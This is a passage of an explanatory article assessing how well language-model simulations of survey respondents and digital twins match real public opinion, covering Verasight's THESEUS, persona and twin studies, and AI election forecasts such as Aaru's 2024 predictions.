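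4. GPT-5.4 read each agent's profile, reasoned through it and gave a probability for every answer to 16 questions. An agent might be 65% likely to approve of Trump, 30% likely to disapprove and 5% likely to be unsure.
5. The team weighted the agents to match census figures and the political makeup of the real interviews, then averaged their probabilities.

The error averaged 6.6 points across all 16 questions. The table shows ten of them, and its last column converts the error into total variation distance to correct for the number of answer options.

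| Question | Options | Average error | Respondents in the wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote for Congress | 3 | 1.8 points | 3% |
| Trump's job approval | 3 | 2.1 | 3% |
| Cost of military operations in Iran | 3 | 4.6 | 7% |
| Tariffs | 5 | 5.3 | 13% |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 3 | 8.8 | 13% |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 3 | 9.2 | 14% |
| Higher taxes on corporations and high earners | 6 | 6.1 | 18% |
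| Federal budget priorities | 4 | 11.0 | 22% |
| Considering a third-party candidate | 5 | 10.1 | 25% |
| Awareness of the strike on Venezuela | 5 | 12.8 | 32% |

The first two results are good. A simple random sample of 1,000 people would miss Trump's approval by about one point by chance, and real polls, which need weighting, do somewhat worse. On polarized political questions, THESEUS had about 60% less error than Verasight's first experiments. But simulation is least needed for these questions, because pollsters ask them every week.

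Morris and colleagues attribute the poor results to recent events, unfamiliar policies and questions where party identity is a weak predictor of opinion. The last explanation fits best. Simulated answers to a question about the cost of military operations in Iran were among the more accurate, even though it also concerned recent news, probably because opinion on it follows party lines. Unfamiliarity is also unlikely to explain the poor results on deportation, which is a familiar subject.

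The prompt may have caused some of the error. Earlier tests had produced almost no undecided people, so the designers told GPT-5.4 how often to expect them: 2% to 5% on presidential approval, and 18% to 35% on policies that few people think about. The prompt named DC statehood, budget tradeoffs, third-party reform and deportation policy as topics that many Americans have never considered. The system's five worst questions were on these four topics and Venezuela. The designers may have named the topics because they knew they were hard, but the instruction may also have created too many undecided agents. The published averages can't separate these explanations. Either way, the designers supplied part of the answer, and a client with a new question would have to guess the share of undecided people without a survey to go by.

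Having the model reason through each profile before it answered reduced the error most, from about 8.0 points to 6.7. Other changes made little difference. Going from 500 agents to 5,000 lowered the error from 6.8 points to 6.7. Combining GPT with Claude left it about the same, as one would expect if the two make similar mistakes.

The errors were largest for the political groups clients are most likely to ask about, at 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. Simulated Democrats were less left-leaning than real ones, and simulated Republicans were less right-leaning.

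### Why groups come out too far apart or too close together

In the Pew study, by contrast, the simulation exaggerated differences between demographic groups. Pew's researchers tested digital twins. Strictly, these are simulated respondents built from data about particular real people, but companies also use the term for any detailed persona, including the agents in THESEUS. According to Smith, the synthetic respondents also made some answers look nearly universal. In the project's overview, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) reports that the method estimated the public mood poorly and made especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Pew isn't neutral either, since it runs its own panel and regards talking to people as essential to measuring opinion, although it doesn't sell surveys as Verasight does.

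The two results are partly compatible, because Pew's summary concerns demographic groups and the flattening Verasight found concerns parties. But Verasight's own tests found both exaggeration and flattening. In the 2025 test, Morris found that the model exaggerated polarization and placed Black respondents too far to the left. A year later, THESEUS pulled Democrats and Republicans toward the middle. The panel and the country were the same in both tests, but the model, the form of answer requested in the prompt and the source of each persona's politics had changed.

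The first two changes could produce both patterns even if what a model has learned about voters stays the same. In a hypothetical electorate divided equally between Democrats and Republicans, 90% of each party voted for its own candidate. The president's approval is 10% among loyal Democrats, 90% among loyal Republicans and 40% among people who crossed over. The table shows how three flawed procedures would change these figures.

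| Source of the answers | Democrats who approve | Republicans who approve | Everyone | Gap between parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 13% | 85% | 49% | 72 points |
| Each persona gives only its likeliest answer | 0% | 90% | 45% | 90 points |
| Each probability is a third of the way too close to 50% | 25% | 73% | 49% | 48 points |
| The system assigns party and past vote separately | 25% | 65% | 45% | 40 points |

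The second row resembles the 2025 test, which asked for the most likely answer. That method counts someone with a 90% chance of approving as a certain approver, so minority opinions within each group disappear. This would also explain Pew's nearly universal answers. It also reconciles Pew's finding with Bisbee's, because answers within a group can become too similar while the groups move too far apart. In the invented example, the average variance within each party falls from 0.12 to 0.045 while the gap between the parties grows by 18 points.

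THESEUS avoided this by having the language model give probabilities, but overly cautious probabilities can cause the opposite error, as in the third row. A 73% chance of approving may look reasonable for a single Republican agent, yet the party as a whole still comes out too moderate.

The last row describes a flaw that seems likely in THESEUS, judging from its published method. The team trained separate models to predict party, ideology and past vote from demographics and location. If each model made its draw independently, as the description implies, Democrats who voted for Trump could be far more common among the agents than among real people. The agent in the published example is an independent who is "very liberal" and did not vote in 2024, which is possible but unusual. GPT-5.4 would then give moderate answers for many agents with party labels, and those answers would be appropriate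 given the agents' profiles. The effect would be smaller in a real electorate than in the table, because demographics partly predict both party and vote.

This flaw would also explain a result that Morris and colleagues call paradoxical. Their system did not understate the political variety among Black voters, young people or college graduates, although all three groups lean strongly Democratic. Race, age and education came directly from census records, and the models assigned politics based on them, so each group would keep its usual mix of parties and votes. Only the links among the assigned traits would be damaged. The final weighting matched the party mix within each racial group, but the report mentions no step that would restore the link between party and vote.

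The team estimates that assigning political traits adds about 3.6 points of error and attributes the remaining 3.0 to the language model. That subtraction is doubtful, because errors from two steps can cancel or reinforce each other. The 3.6 points also measure error in national totals for the assigned traits, and those totals can be accurate even when the traits are combined wrongly in individual agents. A simple, direct check would be to give the model the real party, ideology and vote of Verasight's respondents and ask for probabilities as before. If Democrats and Republicans still came out too moderate, the language model would be the cause.

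Prompt and persona design can't fully explain the mismatches between simulated and real answers. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, gave persona prompts to three leading models and compared their answers with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models understated differences between groups on some topics and exaggerated them on others, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. Sometimes two models distorted the same group in different ways on the same question. On some questions, the models erased real differences in lived experience, such as access to services, while exaggerating differences by education, sex and race.

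This may be because people write much more online about what groups supposedly believe than about who managed to see a doctor. A user can't correct simulated data by widening or narrowing every gap by a fixed amount, because the right correction depends on the topic and the model.

### Which groups lose accuracy

Ratto also compared the simulated groups with a simple baseline that gives every group the survey's average answer. Across seven topics, including health, crime, politics and values, the baseline was more accurate. Prompting a model to answer as "a 70-year-old woman without a college degree" thus gave a worse estimate of such women's answers than using the average for everyone surveyed.

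Bang and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Their best model estimated group opinions more accurately than the poll's overall result did, even without being given any real answers. The choice of groups probably explains much of this difference. Ratto studied sex, age, education, race, income and employment. Bang and colleagues also included party, ideology and past vote, where groups lie far from the average and a model that has learned American politics can easily give a closer estimate. When a group is only 4 points from the average, few models can do better than the average. For men and women, Bang and colleagues likewise found that the overall result was much more accurate than the best model. The models and prompts also differed, since Bang and colleagues asked for percentages and Ratto used personas.

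A vendor can therefore choose groups that make its product look good. A model can do well on a test of Democrats and Republicans by reproducing the most familiar division in American politics. That result is little evidence that a client could use the same model to learn how low-income renters differ from homeowners.

In Ratto's results, accuracy was lower for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Pew's finding about Black adults fits this pattern, but its finding about Republicans does not, since they are not disadvantaged in that sense. Courtney Kennedy, who leads survey methods at the Pew Research Center, has also warned in an interview with the center that AI estimates represent Republicans less well, stereotype groups and understate disagreement. THESEUS, by contrast, had a larger error for Democrats. These results give good reason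 to expect uneven accuracy, but they don't support a general rule about which party a simulation will misrepresent more.

Some of the apparent unfairness can come from the sampling floor, which is higher for small minorities because surveys interview fewer of their members. Verasight calculated this floor for its national results by repeatedly drawing 1,000 people from the real interviews. A fair comparison between groups needs the same calculation for each group. The sampling floor explains little of the apparent unfairness to people without a college degree, because any large American survey includes many of them.

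### Percentages or people

If simulating individuals introduces so many errors, a researcher might do better to ask the model directly for a group's percentages. Bang and colleagues found no consistent benefit from personas. The arguments about THESEUS suggest that this is because simulating individuals requires a correct mix of people, realistic combinations of traits and well-calibrated answers for each person, and a mistake in any of these affects the total. Asking for percentages directly avoids the first two requirements but still depends on what the model has learned about the group.

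THESEUS includes a version that combines both methods. Morris and colleagues had the language model estimate the national percentages for each question, then moved the agents' answers so that their average fell halfway between the original total and this estimate. If $p_i$ is agent $i$'s probability of giving an answer and $p_i'$ is the adjusted value,

$$\ln\frac{p_i'}{1-p_i'} = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} + \delta$$

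with the same $\delta$ for every agent. Suppose that three agents have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of supporting a policy, which averages 50%, and that the direct estimate is 60%. The target is then 55%, and the formula moves the agents to about 14%, 59% and 93%. The undecided agent moves most, while the two with firm views stay near where they were.

The adjustment improved accuracy, especially on difficult questions about recent events. So on some questions where a simulated population might have offered something new, a plain national estimate contained information the agents had missed. The paper acknowledges that the adjusted version is a hybrid rather than a pure simulation of individuals.

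By contrast, putting similar information into the prompts lowered accuracy on most questions. When the team gave every agent a summary of current news, the agents treated the summary and the national split they inferred from it as instructions, and their answers converged. Commercial systems that feed news to their agents may have the same problem, although Aaru tailors the news to each agent, which may preserve more variety than one briefing for everyone. Morris cites an earlier experiment by Chu and colleagues (2023) in which models that took in the text of different news sources predicted opinion better, but the correlation with real answers still reached only about 0.4.

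The one remaining advantage of individual simulation is that a researcher can sort the agents into any groups afterward, including ones nobody thought of in advance. The tables for each party in THESEUS show the danger of sorting agents this way. With direct requests, the researcher must name each group beforehand but can then check every estimate against a poll of that group.

### What more elaborate systems might add

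Verasight's series gives some support to Ben Warner of Electric Twin, who objects to judging the whole method by its simplest versions. A more elaborate system did much better on polarized questions than the first attempt, so the results up to August 2025 understated what was possible.

In the same series, some of the usual refinements did not reliably help. Using more agents, newer models and a second model family reduced the total error little or not at all, and adding detail about each person helped on one question and hurt on another. Morris and colleagues explain this by noting that an ordinary statistical model learns from survey data how strongly each trait predicts an answer. A language model learns from text of every kind, which doesn't guarantee that it learns the strength of these relationships, so it can give too much weight to a new detail.

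Verasight did not try training the language model further on survey answers. It expects this could reduce the error, but for new events the training would require new surveys, so the client would be paying for the interviews that simulation was meant to replace. Such training can still be worthwhile when one survey supports estimates on many related questions. But Morris cites Kim and Lee (2024), who reported that their model, which combined a language model with survey data, came within three points of the real figure on only about 12% of entirely new questions.

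THESEUS was also more expensive than it looks. The interviews that supplied its agents' political traits would cost around $65,000 to $70,000 on Verasight's panel, and without them the agents would have had no party or ideology. A firm with a large archive of surveys can spread that cost over many clients. Because the agents rely on these interviews, the quality of a simulated poll may depend as much on the vendor's stock of them as on its AI, so a buyer should ask how old the interviews are and whom they covered.

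Verasight stands to gain if its competitors' products fail, and its system may not resemble theirs. But it published the full prompt, the wording of every question and the error on each, so critics can find weaknesses in the experiment, such as the list of topics for undecided voters. Verasight's later *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares synthetic data with real votes in 14 races and reports a larger error for synthetic data than for polling averages. Vendors who believe their systems do better could run the 16 THESEUS questions and release the results by party, race and education. Because the real answers are now public, they would also need to add questions that no pollster has yet asked.

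## Whether simulated individuals hold real people's combinations of views

A simulation can match the percentage of a public that holds each view and still include respondents whose combination of views no real person holds. Suppose 20% of a public wants the law to ban all abortions, 40% wants it to allow abortion for any reason, and nobody wants both. If a simulation matches both percentages but answers the two questions independently, 8% of its respondents (20% of 40%) will want both. Most comparisons with surveys score one question at a time, so they would miss this error.

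A simulation can also leave out combinations of views that real people hold. Suppose half of a public wants lower taxes and half wants less immigration, with 30% wanting both, 30% wanting neither and 40% wanting one without the other. If every simulated person follows a party line, 50% will want both and 50% neither. The simulation again matches the public's support for each policy, but a campaign using it to look for people who want lower taxes and no cut in immigration would find none. The correlation between the two answers, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always go together, is 0.2 among the real people and 1 among the simulated ones.

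### Digital twins built from interviews

One way to get realistic combinations is to start from real individuals. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built digital twins of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked with each person for about two hours about their life and their views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. To question a twin, the researchers put the interview transcript into a prompt and told a model to imitate the person. Three of the researchers later co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations.

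The original version of the study became known for one number, about 85%. IBM's *Meet your AI twin* reported that the twins matched people's survey answers "with 85% accuracy". As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains, 85% is not the share of answers that the twins got right. People don't always repeat their own answers, so the researchers calculated a ratio:

$$\text{normalized accuracy} = \frac{\text{twin's agreement with the person}}{\text{person's agreement with their own later answers}}$$

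A twin that matches 68% of a person's answers scores 85% if that person repeats only 80% of them.

Park and colleagues have since revised the paper and rerun the twins on a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The ratios in the last column follow from the raw agreement reported in the revision.

| Source of the predicted answers | Answers matched | Ratio to the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
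| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Twin given demographics only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Twin given the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Twin given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Giving everyone the most common answer scores 75% on this scale without using any information about individuals, so a score of 75% or less is little evidence that a twin captures a person's views. Twins built from interviews scored 87%, about halfway between that baseline and people's own consistency. Twins built from both interviews and survey answers scored 92%, about two-thirds of the way. Both improved on demographics, which added almost nothing, but the gains are smaller than the scores alone suggest.

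Scores can also exceed 100%. Someone who gives their usual answer to a yes/no question nine times in ten will agree with themselves on only 82% of retests (0.9² + 0.1²). A twin that always gave the person's usual answer would match them 90% of the time and score 110% (0.90 / 0.82).

Some of the gain came from answers already in the transcripts. The researchers removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview, but the interviews still contained the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For instance, a person who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Predicting from such details is legitimate, but it works only for topics the interview touched on. In the economic games, the interviews did not help, and no twin predicted people's choices better than simply guessing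 the average choice. Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, told Scientific American in *I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here’s What Happened Next* that a two-hour interview doesn't capture "you in anything near your entirety", though it does seem to give a sense of someone's attitudes.

### New questions for the same people

A harder test is to build the twins first and then ask both the twins and their human counterparts about something new. Peng, Gui and colleagues did this in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). They gave each twin one person's answers to more than 500 questions about demographics, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They then invited the same people back for 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes such as attitudes to hiring by algorithm and willingness to share misinformation.

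The researchers scored accuracy by how far a twin's answer was from the person's, relative to the length of the scale. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that gave higher answers.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
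| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics, party and ideology | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The person's answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The 500 answers raised the correlation but did not make the twins statistically more accurate than demographics did. A correlation of 0.197 means that the twins accounted for roughly 4% of the differences between people. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall. The best setup, GPT-4.1 with randomness turned off, reached a correlation of 0.232.

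Correlations from the original Park study were much higher, largely because the two teams calculated them differently. Park's team correlated each person's answers with their twin's across questions. A twin that gave the national average on every question would do well on that measure, because some statements are popular with nearly everyone and others with hardly anyone. Peng and colleagues correlated across people within each question, where the same twin would score zero. Their measure is the one needed to judge whether twins can show which voters support a candidate.

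The Columbia study appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026, and Scimex published the press release under the title *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors' of the people*. In September, Gupta (2026) reported in the Science News article *AI agents aren’t ready to replace humans in behavioral research* on a new study in which digital twins failed to replicate the views of the individuals they were modeled on. This appears to be the same study, so the two reports shouldn't count as separate evidence.

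Peng and colleagues at Columbia found that their twins' answers were closer to those of a generic persona than to those of the real person. Park and colleagues responded in their revision with the opposite result. Their twins with interview and survey data matched the person 73% of the time and a generic persona 64%. The studies used different models and different background information, but the questions probably explain more of the difference in results. Park's twins answered a general survey about politics, religion and family, which is close to what people had discussed in the interviews. The Columbia twins were tested on new studies that often had little to do with the 500 questions.

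Less detailed personas gave similar results for individuals in a European study. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, simulated 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey from 28 countries and compared simulated and real answers to 15 attitude questions. (Florès is affiliated with FlashInsight as well as a Paris university.) Simulated answers correlated with the matched person's answers at 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. These correlations should be judged against a maximum of about 0.44 rather than 1. The researchers estimate that maximum as the square root of 0.192, because the facts in the personas together accounted for only 19.2% of the variation in real people's answers.

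But the profile accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the simulated answers as in the real ones, with both amounts measured in units of the human variation. The simulated respondents resembled the typical person with their profile more closely than real people with that profile did.

### When individual errors matter

Someone who needs only a group's average may not care whether each twin is right, and the average can be accurate even when the individual correlation is low. The average can also be wrong when the correlation is high. If every twin answered one point too high on a seven-point scale, the correlation would be a perfect 1, but the average would also be one point too high.

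A tester has to compare the averages directly to judge them. In the Columbia study, the twins' average differed from the human average by 0.352 standard deviations on a typical outcome, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues compare this to the error from surveying roughly ten people. A pollster would object that the twins' errors tend to go in the same direction and don't cancel out.

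Suchecki and Florès think simulated respondents are still useful for comparing broad segments of a population, testing draft questionnaires and exploring the likely direction of an effect. They advise against using them as twins of individuals or to study differences within a segment. That seems sensible, although nobody in these studies made a real decision with simulated data and measured how much worse it turned out. Combinations of views matter most to a client who wants to find voters with a particular mix, or to sort simulated people into new groups afterwards.

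### Opinions that fit together too well

Political scientists have argued since the 1960s that most people form opinions issue by issue, and that consistent ideologies are found mainly among those who follow politics closely. Simulated people are much more consistent. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared personas run on 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. A single underlying dimension accounted for a substantially larger share of the variation in the models' answers than in people's answers, and the models missed secondary patterns that cut across the main divide.

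In Park and colleagues' revised paper, a single dimension accounted for 14% of the variation among real participants, 43% among twins given only demographics, and 24% among twins given interviews and survey answers. The average strength of the correlation between two questions was 0.12 among real participants, 0.36 among twins with only demographics, and 0.21 among those with the richer data. The richer data roughly halved both figures for the twins, but left them above those for real participants.

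*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) compared simulated and real opinions on pairs of issues with no obvious connection, such as climate policy and veterans' health care. Across three models and three American surveys, simulated opinions on such pairs were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real ones, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation. The most advanced model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was the most extreme, but it also answered all of a persona's questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent.

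Making the answers more random, by changing the model's settings or telling it that real people hold mixed views, weakens the correlations, but only because random answers are unrelated to anything. Real people with unusual combinations of views mostly still hold them a week later. With one of the models, these changes cut the agreement between a persona's first and second answers to between 33% and 59% of the human level, and a simulated panel would have shown about twice as much opinion change as the real one. When the researchers forced the personas to answer consistently, the excess correlation returned.

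Bang, Kim and Min propose instead giving each persona lasting quirks. Their method assigns each one a level of interest in politics, a degree of importance for each of six basic values and, on some issues, a stated departure from the party line. Personas with less interest in politics depart more often. The method then uses real percentages for each party to correct the overall results. Of the methods they tried on open models, this one gave the most realistic correlations at equal levels of consistency. Its error was still larger than the difference between two samples of real people, and the gains on GPT-6.1 Sol were only partial.

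### People whom no simulated respondent resembles

Correlations describe pairs of questions, and a population can get them about right while still lacking certain kinds of people. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measure this with what they call the respondent coverage gap. (Kumagae works for Hakuhodo DY, an advertising group.) They treat a person's answers to 100 questions as one point in space and find the distance from each real person to the most similar simulated one. Then they take the 95th percentile of those distances, which focuses on the people with the poorest matches, and divide it by the same figure for real people:

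$$\text{RCG} = \frac{d^{95}(\text{real} \to \text{simulated})}{d^{95}(\text{real} \to \text{other real})}$$

A value of 1 means the simulation covers the population as well as a second sample of people would. The table shows results for American respondents to the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies.

| Source of the respondents | World Values Survey | Election Studies |
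|---|---|---|
| A second sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical model of percentages and pairwise correlations | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Independent draws from each question's real percentages | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| The same six, with every question's percentages corrected | 1.13 to 1.15 | 1.18 to 1.23 |

All six language models did worse than a procedure that draws each answer independently, ignoring every connection between questions, as in the abortion example. But the procedure had an advantage because it started with the right percentages. Once the language models had those percentages too, they did better than the procedure, so they have evidently learned something about which views go together. They still did worse than the simple statistical model, which had its own advantage because it had access to the real answers of the people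 used to score it.

The six models failed in two ways. Some produced simulated people who clustered around typical profiles, leaving real people with less typical views without a match. Others produced combinations of answers to the Election Studies questions that were unusually far from those of any real respondent. Larger samples helped little. With 10,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones, three open models still had gaps of 1.09 to 1.13 on part of the World Values data. The main tests used small or inexpensive models with little or no reasoning. Two stronger models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had slightly smaller gaps than the independent draws on the Election Studies questions but didn't do as well as the statistical model.

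### Labels supplied in the prompt

The most extreme figures for compression come from Fuentes-Jofre and Candia's *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (November 2026). They started with the choices of 1,991 Chilean, 843 French and 434 Brazilian voters, who had each chosen between 20 pairs of policy proposals. They gave open models each person's age, sex and self-described position on a left–right scale, and asked the models to make the same choices. A separate statistical model then placed people on a map based on their choices.

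The simulated people clustered more tightly on this map than real people did. In the main comparisons, their variance was 0.4% to 10.5% of the human level. Because variance is a squared quantity, their typical distance from the center was about 6% to 32% of the human distance. Some of this clustering was inevitable because, with randomness turned off, a model given three facts about a person must give the same answer for everyone who shares those facts and is shown the same pair. The low variance therefore reflects the sparse personas as much as the model, and more detailed personas would probably spread out more.

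Swapping the positions of the two proposals also changed 12.3% to 31.2% of the choices. A choice that reverses when option A becomes option B is very weak evidence of what a Chilean voter wants, although position can affect real respondents too.

The prompt for the model Qwen3-32B included the political position of each Chilean it simulated. From the model's choices, a classifier could tell whether a simulated person was on the left or the right 92.5% of the time, compared with 67.4% from real people's choices. This higher accuracy isn't evidence of political insight, because the classifier was recovering a label that the researchers had put in. When they removed the label, accuracy across the models tested fell to between 52% and 56%, slightly worse than always guessing the more common side.

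The high score points to a fault. Real people's choices reveal their political position only loosely, because many left-wing people like some right-wing proposals. Qwen3-32B applied the political label so rigidly that its choices made the position easy to infer, yet it agreed with the matched person only 52.3% of the time, barely better than chance. A vendor who shows that its simulated conservatives "sound conservative" has likewise not shown that they share the views of the individuals they simulate.

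How the model interpreted the label also depended on the prompt's wording. The original prompt gave the position only as a number. Adding that one end of the scale meant extreme left and the other extreme right changed between 20% and 28% of the choices. In Chile, the proposals that divided the simulated left from the simulated right had tended to be the opposite of those that divided real people (a correlation of −0.44). With the added words, the correlation became 0.41, but the simulated Chileans remained at least as tightly bunched as before.

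In a related test, Robbani (2026, *Readable, Faithful, Used*) replaced a persona's whole identity, using pairs of traits such as race and religion. This moved the predicted percentages by less than 2% of their error, so a prediction that was 20 points off would have shifted by less than half a point. The shift also didn't reliably go toward the new group's real answers. The model's internal activity distinguished the groups in a pattern that partly resembled their real differences of opinion, but hardly any of this affected its answers.

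Robbani mainly studied Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, and the result doesn't describe current commercial models. In the European study, identity had far too much influence. But the test costs little to run, and vendors could try it on their own systems by exchanging the group labels and checking whether the answers move in the right direction and about as far as the real groups differ.

### How identity groups get flattened

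Multiple-choice answers can't show how a simulated person explains a view. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) uses free-text answers from 3,200 people and four models, covering 16 groups defined by race, gender, age or disability. Some participants wrote as members of their own group and others imitated a group they didn't belong to, so the researchers could check which set of answers the models' answers resembled more.

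On questions about life in a particular group, the models' versions of White people, non-binary people and people with impaired vision were mostly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the group members' own answers. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to fully see images of crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues attribute the resemblance to outsiders' imitations to the training text. Authors seldom mention their own identity, so a phrase such as "a blind person" often comes from someone writing about blind people. Using a name common among Black Americans in the prompt, instead of the words "Black man" or "Black woman", usually brought answers closer to those of Black participants.

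The answers within each group were also too alike. Across 100 responses to a question, the GPT models tended to cover only three of five possible positions. When asked what life is like for non-binary people, models often described the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored, while some non-binary participants wrote about how varied pronouns and identities are. Raising the randomness until GPT-4's wording was as varied as the participants' made it write nonsense, and its range of meanings was still narrower than theirs.

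These models date from 2023, so their scores are out of date, but the newer systems described above still lack variety. It is harder to say whether newer models still sound like outsiders, because the later studies compare only the options chosen, not the explanations. For example, a simulated blind voter could pick the most common answer on immigration among blind voters but give a reason that none of them would recognize.

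## Predictions made before the votes were counted

An election result is better reference data than a survey because officials count every valid vote, so the totals have no sampling error. But thousands of articles report the result of any major election, so in a test on a past election (a backtest), a model trained on those articles may reproduce the result from memory. Only a forecast fixed before the vote rules this out completely.

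### Reproducing the 2020 election

In *Will Trump Win in 2024?*, Yu, Weng and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model trained on data up to 2023, to simulate the 2020 presidential election in 21 states. They generated artificial voters from census data, using a method that co-author Zheng Li of the company Arima had helped develop. The first of their three procedures gave the model only each voter's demographics, and the second added the candidates' biographies and platforms. The third asked the model to estimate how liberal or conservative the voter was before predicting the vote.

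The third procedure predicted the correct winner in all 10 safe states and in 9 of the 11 competitive ones, missing Arizona and North Carolina. *A Large-Scale Simulation on Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Political Science* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the paper, reports an average error of 5.2 points on the Republican share of the two-party vote, compared with 22.8 and 15.0 for the simpler procedures.

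One side result suggests that GPT-4o was using memorized election results. When the researchers simulated real respondents to the American National Election Studies without giving the model their ideology, its predictions favored that year's winner more than the respondents did. Simulated support for Trump was 63% in 2016, against 48% among the real respondents, and 30% in 2020, against 41%. Adding information about the candidates moved the simulated figures to 66% and 10%. A liberal slant in the model could explain the error in 2020 but not in 2016. The two surveys recorded somewhat different facts about people, so memorization isn't the only explanation.

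Researchers' knowledge of the result can also influence a backtest. Yu and colleagues compared their procedures on the 2020 election and kept the one that came closest to the actual result. Even if GPT-4o had memorized nothing about that election, they would have selected a procedure that fitted it.

Yu and colleagues raise the memory problem themselves, and they also simulated the 2024 election with models they describe as trained on earlier text. GPT-4o's average error was 3.5 points. The first version of their paper describes the forecast as made in advance, but it is dated November 7, 2024, two days after the election. The forecast gave Kamala Harris 270 electoral votes and Donald Trump 268, so the researchers had evidently not adjusted it to fit Trump's victory. *GA-S$^3$* (2025), which presents a rival method, reports that the forecast picked the wrong winner in five of 15 battleground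 states.

An average error of 3.5 points is also only about as good as someone would have achieved by assuming that every state would vote as it had in 2020, since Trump's share of the two-party vote rose by about 3 points nationally between 2020 and 2024.

### Aaru's forecast for 2024

In September 2024 Aaru, whose simulated "poll" Axios later reported, publicly forecast that Harris would win the national popular vote by 4.2 points. Its co-founders, Cameron Fink and Ned Koh, told the news site Semafor that month that they had predicted a New York Democratic primary in June to within 371 votes. The article, *No people, no problem* (Albergotti, 2024), cites no copy of that forecast published before the primary. Fink also predicted that "no traditional poll will exist by the time the next general election occurs".

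Semafor then asked Aaru for a forecast of the presidential election. The firm simulated at least a thousand voters in each key state and let them read news until midnight on the Sunday before the vote. Chua (2024) published the results on November 4 in *An AI polling startup makes its predictions for the 2024 US election*. Trump had a 73% chance of winning Arizona and a 62% chance in both North Carolina and Georgia. Harris was favored in Michigan (63%) and narrowly favored in Nevada (53%), Pennsylvania (52%) and Wisconsin (51%). Two days earlier, according to Silver Bulletin, Aaru had put her chance of winning the election at 50.5%.

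Trump won all seven states. The day after the election, Fink defended the forecast in Semafor's *AI polling company defends wrong predictions on the US election* (2024). "Statistically speaking, we're within the margin of error," he said, "so we did well." He added that 53–47 is not significantly different from 48–52.

That defense treats chances of winning as if they were shares of the vote. A candidate with a 53% chance of winning is almost as likely to lose as to win, whereas 53% of the vote would be a six-point lead. Margins of error apply to vote shares, and even a vote share from simulated voters wouldn't have one, because nobody drew those voters at random from the public. Aaru could instead have estimated its uncertainty from the errors of many earlier forecasts.

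Fink was right that Trump's win did little to discredit Aaru. The firm had given Trump a 49.5% chance of winning and Silver Bulletin's model had given him 51.8%, so the outcome favors Silver Bulletin by a ratio of only 1.05 to 1. A Harris win would have been equally weak evidence in Aaru's favor.

The state forecasts are slightly more informative. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. Aaru's seven forecasts average 0.23, which is slightly better, even though Aaru had the wrong favorite in four states, because three of those four forecasts were close to even. But one national shift in opinion moves all seven states together, so they amount to far fewer than seven separate tests.

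Aaru's September projection was easier to prove wrong. Trump won the popular vote by about 1.5 points, so the projection was off by almost 6 points, although some voters may have changed their minds in the seven weeks before the election.

Even an excellent forecast would have left doubt about the source of its accuracy, since agents that read the news also read about polls. *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms* (Wheeler, 2026) describes an informal test of this from October 2026. When ten chatbots could consult polls and betting markets, all ten predicted that the Democrats would win the Senate, which they did. Without that material, six predicted that the Republicans would keep it. A firm that wants to show what its simulated voters add would have to keep polls and forecasts away from them, or at least produce predictions more accurate than the polls they read.

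Aaru has since taken its forecast page down. It says its models have improved, but Silver Bulletin wrote in April 2026 that the firm had shared no examples of beating the polls. The report with Ernst & Young contained no advance predictions. Koh told the business magazine Fortune (2026) that Aaru trains its agents on behavior, which he considers more objective than survey answers. The firm admits that it failed to predict what individuals such as Trump and the central banker Jerome Powell would do.

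### Fourteen Senate races in 2026

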